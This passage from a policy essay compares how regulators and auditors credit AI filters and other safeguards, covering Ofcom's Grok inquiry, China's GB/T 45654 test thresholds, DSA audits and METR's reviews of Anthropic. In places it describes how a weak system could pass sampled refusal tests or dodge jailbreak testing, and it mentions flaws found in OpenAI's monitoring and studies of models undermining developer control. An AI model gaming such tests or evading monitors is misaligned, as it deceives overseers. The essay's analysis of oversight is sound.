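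Ofcom had consulted on its additions in April and June 2025, so this addition took at least 17 months to reach a final decision. The surge of Grok images began and ended during that time. Consultation lets companies and civil-liberties groups point out mistakes, but a safe harbour based on a list will tend to lag behind the newest ways of causing harm.

The Act also contains a process that could be used to measure detection tools directly. Ministers can set minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom or a body it appoints then accredits the tools that meet them. Ofcom can require a platform to use an accredited tool where this is necessary and proportionate. In its May 2026 advice on those standards, Ofcom preferred audit-based accreditation and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).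 An audit may be cheaper, but an assessor can't learn a classifier's bypass rate unless somebody tests it.

### Ofcom's Grok inquiry

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026 and had reached no findings against the company nearly 11 months later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and took adequate measures against it. If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

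Ofcom called X's mid-January restrictions on Grok a "welcome development", as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports, but kept the case open. Its researchers planned to test X and Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Such tests provide better evidence than a description of a filter, but Ofcom's October update on the case included no results from them.

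In that update, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography in certain circumstances. X had fixed this problem, which was not directly related to Grok. Ofcom promised another update by the end of the year. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must publish provisional findings and let X respond before making a final decision.

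The Act also has a gap in scope similar to the one in the EU's Digital Services Act. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, it covers an AI chatbot only if the service lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography. Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Even a perfect code would therefore not have covered the website and app where AI Forensics found the most explicit material.

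X's dealings with Ofcom over a different issue show that a company can meet an agreed target without solving the underlying problem. In May 2026, Ofcom accepted X's commitments to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly. X met the targets, but in October Ofcom still had serious concerns about how X handled such content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Faster review is easy to measure and probably does some good, but it doesn't show whether reviewers make the right decisions or how much illegal material goes unreported.

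### Letting testers examine the model

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also addresses the models that make the images. It creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. In August 2026, the official text still marked the offence as not in force. The offence covers a model that someone has retrained for this purpose but, on its ordinary meaning, does not cover a general image model that could also produce such images.

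Testing whether a general model can produce abuse images raises the same legal problem as under the EU ban, because a tester who succeeded could face prosecution. In a House of Lords debate, one speaker described "significant legal jeopardy" for developers and safety organisations (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). According to a memorandum published by UK Parliament, developers also could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a repair had worked. A company could therefore truthfully say it had a filter against abuse images but have no lawful way to measure the filter's bypass rate.

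The new Act lets ministers authorise testers by regulation and give them a legal defence. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology companies and child safety charities could test models before release. Hanson (2025) told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

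A regulator could learn far more from this than from a list of installed software. An authorised tester could make the same requests with the filters off and then on, to separate what the model can make from what the filters stop. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the measures would make systems "safe at the source". They can help with that but can't ensure it, because a legal defence permits testing without requiring anyone to test a model or withhold one that fails. The BBC reports that some campaigners wanted more.

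### The numbers in China's standard

Chinese regulators already expect providers of generative AI to test their models. Providers that had to register a service with the authorities assessed it under *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), issued by TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, and submitted a report. A fuller version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654, 2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose own services it covers, helped draft it.

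Both documents list 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to discrimination, defamation and unreliable medical information. "Safety" here therefore includes political censorship. A service can score well because it reliably refuses to criticise the state, so a foreign regulator can learn little from the score about whether the service would help someone make a weapon.

The keyword list should contain at least 10,000 entries, and the provider should update it every week. Each of eight risks, most of them political, needs at least 200 keywords, and each of nine kinds of discrimination needs at least 100. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider can choose the other 7,500 freely and could fill them with spelling variants.

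The other numerical tests work as follows:

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of listed risks |
| Content the model generates | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of listed risks |
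| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

These figures aren't equally binding. *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a ChineseStandard.net catalogue entry, lists GB/T 45654 as a recommended national standard, although the standard is meant to support official registration and testing. Only the 90% figure is in its main requirements. The keyword minimum, the refusal rates and the two pass marks for training data are in an appendix of reference methods. In 2024, TC260 had made the pass marks requirements but only recommended a list of 10,000 keywords, and missing a recommendation didn't affect the overall result.

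The requirement in the last row of the table gives the Chinese standard an advantage over the EU's Code of Practice, which does not require developers to report false-positive rates. A Chinese provider can't pass by refusing everything or by blocking every sensitive subject, because the questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and beliefs.

### Which tests a filter can help a service pass

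GB/T 45654 defines "model-generated content" as what the model directly outputs, before any other processing. So on paper, an external filter that removes bad answers after that point shouldn't count towards the 90% pass mark. The refusal tests also refer to the model, and the 2025 version moved the duty to refuse from the chapter on service measures to the one on the model itself.

The definition doesn't settle what happens if an input filter blocks a question before it reaches the model. A tester might also type the questions into the finished product because that is easiest, and the filters would then help the service pass. To apply the definition properly, the tester needs a version of the system with the filters switched off.

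At least one test, the one for intellectual property, does examine the whole service. An assessor enters questions through the service's interface and checks whether the service handles the risk of infringement effectively. A service could pass this test because of a filter, though the standard sets no numerical pass mark.

Filters are nevertheless compulsory. A provider must use keywords, classifiers or other means to detect illegal or "unhealthy" input, and must suspend service to users who keep entering it. The 2024 version called for measures such as suspension after three of these inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 version lets the provider choose the number but requires it to announce the rule. If a model runs on a user's device, the provider must also include software that checks the model's answers on the device.

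To assess the input filter, the inspector reads the technical documentation and confirms that it describes a detection mechanism. The reference methods do not include attacking the filter or measuring its bypass rate. Under China's standard, inspectors therefore measure the model's own behaviour but mostly check only that a filter exists. An input filter that missed half of all harmful messages could pass this check as easily as one that missed 1%.

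The tests of training data concern model-level safety, but they tolerate a lot of unwanted material. A provider must reject any source with more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content, but if 2% of a billion-document dataset were unsuitable, it would still contain 20 million unsuitable documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove an entire area of biological knowledge.

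### How a weak system could pass

Another weakness of the software check is that the provider can use the same keywords or classifier to clean the training data and then to check it. The software will probably miss whatever it missed the first time, so data cleaned by a poor filter could still appear nearly perfect. The 4,000 items that people read are a useful safeguard, but a sample of that size can easily contain no examples of a rare kind of harmful document.

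The 90% mark applies to the average across all 31 risks. Suppose a provider's bank has 2,000 questions, of which the minimum of 50 concern violence and pornography. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those. If the model gives a harmful answer to all of them and passes everything else, it scores about 97.5%. An assessor who saw only the total would not know that the model had failed every question on one subject.

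A provider can also pass by chance. A model with a true refusal rate of 94% has better than a one in four chance of refusing at least 95% of forbidden questions in a sample of 300. Neither document limits how many samples a provider may draw. If a provider drew four independent samples and reported the best, its chance of passing would rise to roughly 70%. The standard also encourages providers to train the model on a bank of risky questions and then retest it, but doesn't require them to keep those questions out of the final assessment.

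Most importantly, the numerical tests don't have to include jailbreaks. The provider has to monitor for malicious inputs, but the assessor checks this by reading documents and logs. The 95% refusal rate therefore has the same weakness as the 95% figure for the hypothetical biology filter.

Biological weapons and hacking are not among the 31 named risks either. In a general passage, TC260 told providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it set no tests for them. The 2025 standard omits the passage.

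There is little independent evidence on how well Chinese services meet these tests. Under the 2024 rules, a provider could assess itself if the people responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal compliance signed the report. The report went to the authorities, but the provider did not have to publish its scores. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated GB/T 45654, considers it "unclear how enforceable" the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models. That doubt is reasonable, but it is not evidence that providers are failing.

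### What the two lists make easy to check

Ofcom can find out fairly quickly whether a platform runs hash matching. It could have someone add the hash of a harmless picture to the database and then upload the picture. This test wouldn't show how many new abuse images the platform lets through. A Chinese inspector can learn more about how the model behaves by counting keywords, drawing questions and calculating a score. But neither the British check nor the Chinese score measures how a filter performs against someone trying to defeat it.

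Lists still have advantages. They give platforms certainty, which the EU's deepfake ban does not. A British platform can read the code, install the measures that apply to it and know whether it complies. The regulator can also point to a missing measure without first proving that the omission caused harm. Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures* reports that Snap, under pressure from Ofcom, committed to adopting every measure against grooming in the illegal-harms codes.

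Rules that list filters are also cheaper to follow, which matters most to small firms. A file-hosting company with ten employees can't hire experts to attack its systems for 1,700 hours, as Anthropic did, but it can check uploads against a database that somebody else maintains. If the law instead required every firm to prove that its safeguards worked, large companies would cope, but many small ones might close or ignore the law.

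The strongest argument for lists is that they can raise the standard of the worst services. In mid-January 2026, Grok complied with 82% of the Reuters reporters' plain requests. A rule requiring a service to refuse 95% of plainly forbidden requests, tested with 300 questions on that subject, would have exposed the problem in a day. Such a test is far too easy for a model that could help build a weapon, but a service that fails it shouldn't be on the market.

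A minimum standard helps only if the worst services have to meet it. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, told a parliamentary committee in October that collecting fines from overseas sites with no British assets can be particularly difficult (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). If a site has since blocked British users or otherwise complied, Ofcom also can't get a court order against it solely because it hasn't paid. Griffiths suggested changing this.

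Britain could keep most of these advantages without treating the list as conclusive. A company that followed a code could be presumed to have complied unless Ofcom showed that the company knew of a serious risk the listed measures did not address. A small file host would still have clear instructions, but a large platform that added an image generator could no longer rely on a database of old pictures. The EU's Code of Practice already works somewhat like this, because following it doesn't conclusively prove compliance. Companies would lose some of the certainty that makes a safe harbour attractive, but the loss would fall mostly on those that already knew the list was not enough.

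## What auditors check when a company points to its safeguards

Ofcom preferred audits to compulsory independent testing when it advised ministers on tools for detecting child abuse images. But an audit can involve anything from reading a policy document to spending weeks trying to break a filter. A regulator needs to know what the auditor did before it relies on an audit to count a safeguard as risk mitigation.

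### Existence, operation and effect

An auditor can check three things about a filter. The easiest to check is whether the company has the filter and describes it in its documents. The second is whether the filter runs on all the traffic it should cover, with the settings the company described. The third is how much harm the filter prevents, including when people try to get around it.

Suppose a company says its filter blocks 95% of harmful requests. An auditor who checks only that the filter exists reads the design document, sees the software and accepts the figure. An auditor who checks how the filter is used finds in the logs that some business customers, who send 20% of the harmful requests, bypass it. The filter can stop only 76% of all harmful requests (0.8 × 0.95). An auditor who checks how well the filter works also hires people to attack it, and finds that it blocks only 70% of their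 reworded requests. If everyone reworded their requests that well, the filter would stop 56% of all harmful requests (0.8 × 0.7), and fewer if more people found the unfiltered route.

Auditors check that filters are operating because filters can stop working as described. A commentary on Anthropic's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the company disclosed an eleven-month "classifier gap" that it hadn't noticed earlier. Anthropic then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". A gap that long could open and close between two annual audits, so an auditor who looked at the system only on the day of the visit would miss it.

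### Who audits the platforms

The largest regular audits of online safeguards take place under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Very large platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the report must recommend improvements.

Holznagel (2025) explains in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EU rules on DSA audits require auditors to analyse whether a platform's mitigation measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". But the same rules require tests only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts", and most of their detailed instructions concern how the platform assessed its own risks.

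The first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), published in late 2024, covered 19 services. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the audits. Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and mitigate risks, and Albert found that auditors mostly checked procedures for these duties. They looked at whether a platform had a documented process and whether it had matched each risk to a mitigation. Most opinions were positive, sometimes with comments. Only X received negative opinions. The auditors gave no opinion on these duties for four other services, all under investigation by the European Commission.

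KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round of audits. On the duty to mitigate risks, auditors gave 30% of them a positive opinion, 43% a positive opinion with comments and 9% a negative one, and reached no conclusion on the other 17%. By contrast, 43% of opinions were negative on whether platforms promptly told people what had happened to their reports of illegal content. Platforms may be worse at sending notices than at reducing risks, but notices are also easier to audit, because an auditor can check them against a timestamp and has no comparable record of harm that a filter prevented.

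KPMG sees steady improvement between the two rounds of audits. Across all duties, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. But KPMG is itself one of the auditors, and the same figures would appear if auditors had become more lenient. KPMG also reports that auditors often checked the risk duties by both testing the company's internal controls and examining results directly. That should be better than reading procedures alone, although KPMG still found that platforms had trouble linking their mitigations to measurable controls.

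### What EY tested at YouTube

EY's first audit of YouTube shows that an auditor can give an opinion after little testing. To check the risk assessment, EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasoning YouTube had used to score each risk. For the recommender system, which chooses the videos people see, EY inspected documentation and code and confirmed that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. This was partly a check of how the system operated. Holznagel could not tell from the report whether EY had questioned YouTube's criteria or formed its own view of the risks.

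None of the tests Holznagel quotes involved a content filter. EY also wrote that it gave no "opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithmic systems. Read in its ordinary sense, this disclaimer covers YouTube's filters, because software that detects forbidden videos is an algorithmic system. Even so, YouTube was not among the services that received a negative opinion on risk mitigation, or no opinion at all. A regulator who read only the audit opinion could easily assume that EY had found the filters effective.

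EY, Google's auditor, explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended. Holznagel objects that this is a reason to test them, which seems right. In EY's defence, the DSA sets no benchmark for an effective filter, so EY would have had to invent one. It also avoided setting benchmarks in its Facebook audit, where its agreement with Meta let Meta define ambiguous legal terms. For example, Meta decided that users post illegal content "frequently" once they have committed seven violations in a year. EY could check whether Facebook followed that rule, but not whether the threshold was too high.

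The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, broken down by language. These could come closer to a bypass rate. KPMG reports that auditors criticised some platforms for leaving the figures out. This mainly tests whether the figures were published, and published figures can still mislead. If one post in 1,000 is illegal, a filter that blocks nothing is 99.9% accurate. An assessor would need separate bypass and false-positive rates, along with the posts used to measure them.

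### The auditor that X replaced

FTI Consulting was tougher on X in the first round. It wrote that it had "not seen evidence" that X conducted its risk assessments robustly and effectively. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but couldn't produce that assessment when FTI asked. Even checking only whether an assessment exists can expose a problem if the auditor insists on seeing it.

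FTI also challenged how X had counted its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy purely as a safeguard, and FTI expected X to consider the added risk from leaving the posts up. An assessor could raise the same objection about an AI filter if having the filter led a developer to release a more dangerous model.

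X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which followed industry guidance and withheld its conclusions on duties under investigation. KPMG found no negative opinion on any individual duty in X's second audit.

BDO's audit covered the period up to June 2025 and appeared in late November, about a month before the surge of Grok images. BDO could have objected that X had left Grok out of its risk reports, but it gave no conclusion on the relevant duties. An objection might not have changed anything, given how X had responded to FTI, but it could have put the problem on record.

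Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* also criticises the first round of DSA reports for being vague about the data, metrics and methods used to conclude that mitigations work. A year later, EPD's *The Digital Services Act* found no meaningful progress in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. Albert thinks the audits provide some basic visibility but reduce difficult social and technical problems to "a checklist of documentation and internal controls".

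### New York's hiring-algorithm law

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires a more precise measurement, though it covers software that scores or ranks job applicants rather than AI filters. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, and they must publish the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination. The auditor therefore measures an outcome, which EY did not do at YouTube. But the law sets no pass mark and doesn't oblige an employer to stop using a tool with a poor ratio.

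For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and transparency notices from 13 (3.3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software, and the law gives employers substantial discretion to decide whether their systems are covered. An employer could conclude, for instance, that its tool falls outside the law because it only advises a human recruiter.

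New York City did little to check whether companies complied with Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. DCI Consulting, which performs the bias audits, says in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to do better.

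An employer with a bad impact ratio had a reason not to publish it, because rejected applicants could use it against the company. Penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day deter little if the city rarely notices violations. The students' results are consistent with employers hiding bad ratios, but also with many employers believing they were exempt. The same problem could arise with AI filters, because an accurate test does little good if the company can decide that the test doesn't apply.

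### METR's review of Anthropic

Reviews of frontier developers go deeper into the technical arguments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

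The safeguards included software that monitors how Anthropic's own staff and systems use the models, and classifiers that block some actions. Like the filters that stop customers asking about weapons, these sit outside the model, though they serve a different purpose. Anthropic had argued that models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. It claimed only that the safeguards were "somewhat likely" to help if misalignment was both undetected and pervasive. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

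The reason for a low risk rating matters, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, and a capable model has a 10% chance of trying. If safeguards stop 90% of attempts, the overall risk is 0.02%. An assessor who gives the safeguards no credit puts it at 0.2%, which might still count as low. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable and the other figures stay the same, the risk is 0.5% with full credit for the safeguards and 5% without it. Two assessors who agreed that the first model was low-risk could therefore disagree sharply about the second.

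Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They assessed an argument about the safeguards' effect but did not try to break the safeguards. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on another subject. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic didn't adequately support the claim in its February 2026 report that the risk from AI automating research was very low. So METR is willing to reject a developer's argument publicly, but few of the accounting firms did this with the platforms' arguments about risk mitigation.

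### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as "employee-like" and says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and equipment at the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

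METR's first long stay at Anthropic showed how much the right to redact can matter. During the project, which overlapped with the October announcement, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it didn't test filters. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for more than 11 weeks. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

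METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

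Test results for filters should be easier to disclose. An evaluator has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret but can still publish the bypass rate, the hours spent on the attack and the access the attackers had.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

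Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, which these agreements don't provide. The limits could matter because an evaluator with access only to a company's alignment tests may never discover that a filter isn't running on part of the company's traffic.

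These arrangements go well beyond a typical DSA audit, and METR's unpaid work avoids one of the conflicts of interest in such audits. But the developer still decides whom to invite, and an evaluator who hopes to return has some reason to stay on good terms with it. Apollo's and Transluce's published plans also concern how models behave, not whether filters stop customers from misusing them. The most relevant example is a separate exercise in which METR stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

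Evaluators also need a claim that they can test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies seldom make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. This is a strong objection to a broad verdict that a model is safe, but it is much weaker for filters, because testers can disprove a claim such as "experts with ordinary access will need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak".

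### How strong is the evidence of checkbox compliance?

The checks differ in what they establish:

| Check | What the assessor did | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| EY at YouTube | Inspected risk scores, documents and code | Existence, and some operation |
| FTI Consulting at X | Looked for the required risk assessments | Gaps in existence |
| Bias audits in New York | Compared selection rates | An outcome, but with no pass mark |
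| The city's own reviews in New York | Looked for violations by employers | Little, since it missed most of the possible ones |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment report | Judged the company's written argument | An opinion about effect, without a new test |
| UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak tests | Attacked the safeguards | Effect, for the attacks it tried |

Companies can pass some audits without showing that their safeguards reduce harm, which makes checkbox compliance possible. The audit opinion on YouTube's risk mitigation is a good example of this opportunity, but it doesn't prove that YouTube's filters are poor or that Google did less to improve them because of the audit.

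A stronger claim is that crediting filters leads AI developers to neglect model-level safety. One way to test this directly might be to compare how much developers spent on refusal training and data filtering before and after an assessor began to credit filters. The DSA audits, the New York study and METR's reviews did not make this comparison. OpenAI's results are weak evidence against the claim, since its models got much better at refusing cybersecurity jailbreaks while the company was also relying on filters. But nobody knows whether OpenAI would have done more if assessors had given filters no credit.

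The stronger claim therefore rests on two imperfect analogies. DSA auditors lacked a benchmark for nearly everything they had to judge, whereas testers can measure a filter's bypass rate. New York's employers could often decide that the law didn't apply to them, which is harder for a developer whose model is above a legal threshold. Both cases make it more plausible that companies will do only what an assessor checks, but neither shows which work they would drop.

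*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated possible safeguards against four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 51% to 84% agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would reduce it, and 62% to 87% said the same of independent audits before release. But the survey assumed that companies would carry out each measure well and that competent regulators would oversee them. Both assumptions are in doubt, so the results don't settle whether regulators should count filters as risk mitigation.

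It is easier to show that developers have an incentive to rely on filters alone than to show that they do so. Suppose a filter lets 5% of harmful requests through, and refusal training would make the model decline half of those. If an assessor checks only that the filter exists, the developer gets the same rating with or without the training. If the assessor attacks the complete system, the training cuts the measured bypass rate from 5% to 2.5%, so the developer has a reason to do it. But if the filter and refusals already bring the rate below the assessor's limit, the developer still has little reason to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. To create that incentive, the assessor would also have to test the model with the filter and refusals removed.

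## How industrial safety standards credit add-on protection, and whether AI can copy them

Engineers who build machines, medical devices and chemical plants have worked with add-on protection far longer than AI developers have. Their standards for machines and medical devices rank such protection below safer design. Chemical engineers also calculate how much credit to give each safeguard.

### Safer design, then guards, then warnings

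A factory press can crush an operator's hand. The manufacturer might be able to prevent this by making the gap too narrow for a finger. If not, it can fit a guard and have the press stop whenever someone opens the guard. It then warns users about any remaining danger. Under ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery, designers consider these measures in that order, and ISO 14971 sets out much the same order for medical devices.

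Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning for this order, which also appears in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. Protection that is part of the product itself will probably keep working, but even a well-designed guard can fail, or someone can defeat it, and people don't always follow instructions. A manufacturer can still sell a press that depends on a guard if it has first done what it can to make the design safer. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act applies a similar order to high-risk AI systems.

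For a language model, removing dangerous material from the training data is the closest thing to narrowing the gap. A filter resembles the guard, and the terms of use resemble the warning label. Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI safeguards in roughly this order, with data first, then changes to the model, then filters and monitoring around it.

Refusal training is harder to classify. It is in the model's weights, so it looks like part of the design, but fine-tuning can remove it and jailbreaks can defeat it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that fragile or reversible changes to a model can create unjustified confidence. They also doubt that anyone can yet rank AI safeguards by effectiveness in advance, because removing training data works much better for some abilities than for others. A regulator that copied the industrial order would therefore have to test whether a safeguard in the weights lasts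 longer than a filter, whereas a machine designer can usually assume that built-in protection outlasts add-ons.

### How a chemical plant credits a safeguard

A chemical plant may have half a dozen safeguards against the same accident, and its managers need to know whether those are enough. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-supported body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reported in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) that companies sometimes settled such questions by "the loudness or persistence of an individual". The book set out a more objective method, which several companies had developed during the 1990s.

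In layer of protection analysis, an engineer estimates how often something will happen that could start an accident. The engineer then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here f₀ is the frequency of the triggering event, f is the frequency of the accident, and each p is a safeguard's "probability of failure on demand". A safeguard that fails one time in ten is credited with making the accident ten times rarer.

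Suppose the gauge that controls the filling of a petrol tank fails once every ten years. A separate alarm should then prompt an operator to close a valve, but this fails one time in ten. If it does, an automatic shut-off with its own sensor and valve should stop the flow, but that fails one time in 100. The tank will overflow 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

Whether that is rare enough depends on what an overflow could do. In 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England and exploded. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance written after that accident, includes a scale for judging such risks. For an accident that could kill up to 50 people, a frequency between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years is tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If every overflow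 from our tank caused a fatal explosion, the frequency of explosions would be at the edge of that range.

Under the British guidance, a safeguard gets credit only if it is effective against the accident, independent of the other safeguards and of the triggering event, and auditable. Some versions of the method split effectiveness into two requirements, that the safeguard is specific to the accident and that it is dependable.

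An effective safeguard has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. An alarm by itself gets no credit because it only detects the danger. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that AI monitoring mainly detects problems, and that it reduces risk only if it leads to timely action. If a developer flags suspicious accounts but takes two weeks to review them, its monitoring does little to stop someone who needs the model's help for only one afternoon.

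A safeguard can also work against one accident but not another, as Primatech, a safety consultancy, points out. A wall around a petrol tank may keep spilled fuel out of the groundwater, but it won't stop a cloud of vapour from exploding. Similarly, hash matching can stop known abuse images but not new ones.

To make a safeguard auditable, the company has to keep documents, work out how the safeguard could deteriorate, decide what to check and how often, and then keep testing it. The British guidance also warns against relying on a manufacturer's figures, because they may come from tests in ideal conditions and the part may do considerably worse in a real plant. The same caution applies to a bypass rate that a developer measured on its own prompts.

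### Credit for the whole safeguard

Relief valves, which open when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, show how an engineer can overestimate a safeguard by looking only at its main part. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that in several companies' studies the relief valves themselves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. However, many plants have shut-off valves on the same pipe, and a closed one makes the relief valve useless. Workers had accidentally left one closed about 1% to 4% of the time, even when a tag showed that it should stay open.

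The industry's 2015 guidance therefore sets the failure probability for this arrangement at 10%. A plant can claim a lower figure if independent audits show that workers leave the valves closed less than 0.5% of the time. It can also install something more reliable, such as switches that prevent the equipment from starting while a shut-off valve is closed.

Assessors of AI models could easily copy this rule. The credit would cover the filter, its settings and every route requests can take to the model. It would start low and rise only after an audit shows that no significant traffic is bypassing the filter. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap is a reason to start low, because even a careful developer can have a route it doesn't know about.

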